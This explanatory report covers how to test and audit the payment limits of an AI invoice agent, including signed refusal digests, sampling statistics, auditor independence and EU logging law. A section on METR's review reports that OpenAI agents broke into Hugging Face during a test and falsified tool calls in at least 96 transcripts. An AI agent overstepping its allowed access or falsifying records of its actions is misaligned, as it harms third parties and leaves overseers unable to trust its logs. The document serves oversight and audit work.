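Tests are safest on a copy of the system, but its settings may differ from the live system's. To test the limits on payment amounts on the live system, the company can use a test supplier whose bank account the company owns, so that it can recover any payment that gets through by mistake. Successful test payments use up part of the daily limit, so the tester should choose a quiet day. Tests that stop the policy engine or the log would interrupt real work, so they should be run on a copy or outside working hours.

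Simultaneous payments need many repetitions because the fault depends on timing. If a race let too much money through in one run out of ten, a single run would miss it 90% of the time. Thirty independent runs would catch it at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

The tester should also keep a separate list of every request sent, because the gate can't record requests during a log outage. At other times, the tester can use the list to check the log. If the tester sent 200 requests and the gate's log has 199 attempts, the log lost one. This check is rarely possible in ordinary use, because nobody knows in advance how many requests the agent will make.

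Checking that nothing happened takes longer than checking a decision, because a bank might carry out a delayed instruction the next morning. The tester should therefore look at the bank's record again after the next working day. The results apply only to the policy version and software that the tester used, so the company should repeat the tests if it changes either.

### Publishing test results in a refusal digest

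Most outsiders can't run these tests, so they have to trust the operator's claim that the system passed. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed document, called a refusal digest, that lets them check some of the evidence themselves. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on January 22, 2027. Sabey developed the digest format for a system that records transfers of authority between agents, but the format could also describe tests of payments.

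The operator publishes a set of attacks, called probes, and runs each one as follows:

1. The operator creates a fresh, isolated copy of the system and sets up the situation, such as an approved order.
2. The operator sends the forbidden request.
3. The digest records the system's exact error message and the complete ledger of signed events from that copy.
4. The digest also lists the forbidden events, meaning those that the ledger would contain if the attack had succeeded.
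5. The operator signs the whole digest.

Here is a constructed probe for the €500 limit, with the ledger shortened to the names of its events:

```json
{
  "id": "payment-above-limit",
  "attack": "Pay an approved invoice of €500.01",
  "guard": "pay-invoice",
  "outcome": "refused",
  "refusal_ground": "amount_above_limit",
  "forbidden_event_types": ["PaymentSent"],
  "events": ["SupplierCreated", "OrderApproved"]
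}
```

A customer who has the operator's public key can check the digest offline. The customer's software verifies the signatures and hashes, confirms that no forbidden event appears under a "refused" outcome, and recounts the results. A digest that accurately reports a successful attack passes these checks, so the customer must also confirm that the system refused every probe.

#### The replay objection

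A dishonest operator could run the probes once and publish the same ledger every week with a new date. To prevent this, the current version of the format adds a 32-byte seed for each run. A published formula uses the seed to generate the identifiers for the setup and to order the steps that don't depend on one another. The customer repeats the calculation and compares the result with the ledger. A ledger reused from last week fails this check because its identifiers came from a different seed.

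The attacks, the rules they test and the forbidden events stay the same in every run. Otherwise, a reader could not tell what the operator had tested.

An operator can't reuse an old ledger under a new seed, but the operator chooses the seeds. It could therefore run a year's worth of probes in one weekend, each with a different seed, and release one digest a week. Sabey recommends deriving each seed from the previous digest, but an operator could prepare that sequence in advance too. A customer could prevent this by sending the operator a random seed on the day of the test, which the format permits. The ledger then couldn't be older than the seed. If an outside service timestamped the digest that evening, the customer would know that the operator produced it that day.

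#### What a valid digest leaves open

In Sabey's design, the system refuses a request before writing anything to the ledger. The ledger therefore contains only the setup, and would look the same if nobody had sent the forbidden request. The only evidence for the error message is the operator's signature. The invoice agent's gate records each attempt before deciding whether to allow it, so a digest of its tests could include the signed attempt and denial. But an operator who controlled the gate's signing key could invent both.

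An operator could also discard a digest that records a failure, fix the fault and run the probes again. Deriving each seed from the previous digest does not reveal the discarded run, because the operator can derive the new run's seed from the last published digest.

Sabey describes the digest as self-attested. He plans for an independent party to run the probes and add its own signature, and for the digest to identify the exact software under test. For now, a customer must take the operator's word that the tested copy matches the live system. A digest also provides no evidence about attacks outside the published set or about the time between runs.

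### The arithmetic of clean results

Suppose the tester draws 300 requests at random from a defined set, such as approved invoices between €500.01 and €10,000, and the gate refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

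If the true failure rate were 1%, every test would pass only 4.9% of the time, so the tester can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

The bound holds only for requests drawn in the same way. If the gate misreads amounts in Swiss francs and all 300 requests were in euros, the tests could not have found the fault. Random amounts are also an inefficient way to test a simple rule. A gate that refuses €6,120 will almost certainly refuse €6,130, while a single test at €500.01 can reveal that the limit is one cent too high. Random tests are more useful for finding faults that depend on heavy load or unusual combinations of fields.

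#### Sampling records

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to look for errors in records, such as invoices whose amounts do not match the log. If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 59 contains at least one wrong record with this probability:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95.2%

If 5% of the records are wrong, an auditor needs to sample 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error, because 58 falls just short. If only 1% are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including an error, and the auditor would need 299 records to reach 95%.

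These figures assume a large collection of records. The agent made only 242 payments in March, so a sample of 59 covers about a quarter of them. If 12 of the 242 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97%. If only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 59 out of 242, or 24%.

A sample with no errors can show that errors are probably uncommon, but it can't show that every payment was within the limit. Software can compare all 242 amounts with the limit in less than a second, so the auditor should check them all instead of sampling. Sampling makes more sense for checks that take a person's time, such as whether an employee inspected the goods before approving an order.

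#### Why neither result covers an adversary

Both calculations rely on random selection, but an attacker chooses the request. Suppose the gate wrongly allows one request in a million because of an obscure fault. Three hundred random tests would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it, while an attacker who knew about the fault would succeed on the first attempt.

If a gate let 1% of forbidden requests through at random, an attacker who knew nothing about it would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. A payment limit therefore needs a failure rate far below 1%, even though a rate just under 1% may be acceptable for a spelling checker.

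If finance staff who falsify records know which 59 payments the auditor will examine, they can correct the records of those payments and leave the rest. The auditor should therefore get a checkpoint of the log before drawing the sample. The sample should come from the bank's record, since a payment missing from the gate's log can't appear in a sample drawn from that log.

For these reasons, the company also needs testers who know how the system works and deliberately look for weaknesses. If they find none, that is useful evidence, but no formula can convert it into a failure rate, because the result depends on their skill and the time they had.

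### Who can check

Five kinds of checker might examine an agent's limits. A company that sells an agent service will have many customers who want to check the agent, while a company that runs an agent only for itself may have none.

| Checker | Usual access | Independence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Settings, logs, staff and live tests | Works for the company, ideally outside the team that runs the agent | Managers can narrow the work or ignore its findings |
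| Customer | Whatever the contract allows | Has its own interest in finding faults | Often sees only documents that the seller chose |
| Paid assessor | Whatever the engagement allows | Separate firm, but usually paid by the company it checks | May want the company to hire it again |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Does not depend on the company | Can act only within its legal powers and with the staff it has |
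| Research evaluator | Whatever the company offers | Often takes no fee | The company can limit or withdraw access |

The company's own staff can run the whole test plan, but a supplier or customer has little reason to trust a report that nobody outside the company has checked. An outside auditor can add credibility if the contract gives them enough access and the right to publish unwelcome findings. To check the daily-limit claim, the auditor should get the payment record directly from the bank, because an employee who exports it could leave out a row.

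Zhao recommends that buyers ask who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain it. The auditor should also report a lost log as a finding separate from the verdict. Otherwise, a company could benefit from losing a log that would have contradicted its claim.

Regulators can have access to a company's systems while remaining independent of the company. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office this kind of access to the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside auditors, and order the company to keep data, provide access to a system and explain it. It can also fine a company that supplies misleading information. The office has to decide to investigate first, so these powers don't mean that anybody has checked a particular agent.

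### METR's review of an OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work in unusual detail, so it shows how an outside investigator's access and independence can affect each other.

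Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to answer seven agreed questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the data they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Their review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report covered what happened before and after the attack. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

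METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers affected some judgments during drafting and redaction.

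#### Checking whether the records were complete

The first set of records contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents whose role nobody had recognized. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used a particular message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

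METR then tested this collection against a separate record, a copy of the board. It drew 100 messages at random from the copy and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

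This is the same method as drawing payments from the bank's record and looking for them in the gate's log. To support a figure of 95% with 95% confidence, METR needed to trace at least 99 of the 100 messages. The sample could not reveal messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, although METR found signs that these were a small minority.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. There was also so much text that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Its analysis contained errors and often reflected the viewpoint of the agents under review.

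#### How independent the review was

Readers of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong criticized the review's narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact. One argued that nobody should call the review independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited METR back twice when the first data were insufficient, and that a limited outside review was better than none.

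METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and described the limits of its own work, so readers can judge what the evidence supports. However, OpenAI chose the period under review, and the two agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of scope. The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved during that period, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's controls now work.

OpenAI also hired other outside advisors, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that they validated key findings and helped identify improvements. An advisor who helps design a repair is less well placed to judge it later, so the invoice company should ask someone else to test any control that its assessor helped build.

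### Law, standards and advice on agent logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logged events must help identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

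These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One stated reason was that the technical standards were late. A high-risk system in use before its date will generally fall under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline.

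An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, Annex III of the Act includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If the company also let its agent screen job applicants, the agent could count as high-risk. Other laws, including ordinary accounting rules, may require payment records even if the AI Act does not.

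| Document | Latest status found | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Adopted; applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems from those dates |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, in its approval stage since August 28, 2026 | Voluntary standard |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, listed as "Under Approval" in September 2026 | Voluntary, but intended to support the AI Act |
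| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Initial public drafts from July and August 2026 | Advice |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | Published in December 2025 | Advice |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is an international standard that provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is more closely tied to the Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what to put in the instructions for use, among other topics.

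CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18229-1* on May 30, 2027, about six months before the first deadline. After publication, the Commission must also list it as a harmonized standard before providers that follow it can presume that their systems meet the Act's requirements that it covers. As of the latest listing, the Commission had not done so.

The NIST documents don't require the company to do anything. AI 300-1 covers documentation for datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later work, so it has no defined place for a payment gate or an approval rule. AI 200-2 covers evaluation. NIST's August post on agent identity is also advice. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends logging the arguments that determine what a tool call does, which would include a payment's amount and recipient. Zhao points out that even a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft such as AIMS binds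 only software meant to follow that draft.

A customer could make this advice binding by contract, requiring the seller to log every amount and payee, repeat the test plan after each policy change and let an outside auditor see the results. For the invoice agent, such a contract may matter more than Article 12, because the article does not specify the records needed to settle a particular claim or require anyone outside the company to write them. A high-risk system could meet the article's logging requirement without giving an auditor enough evidence to tell whether the agent had kept to its limits.
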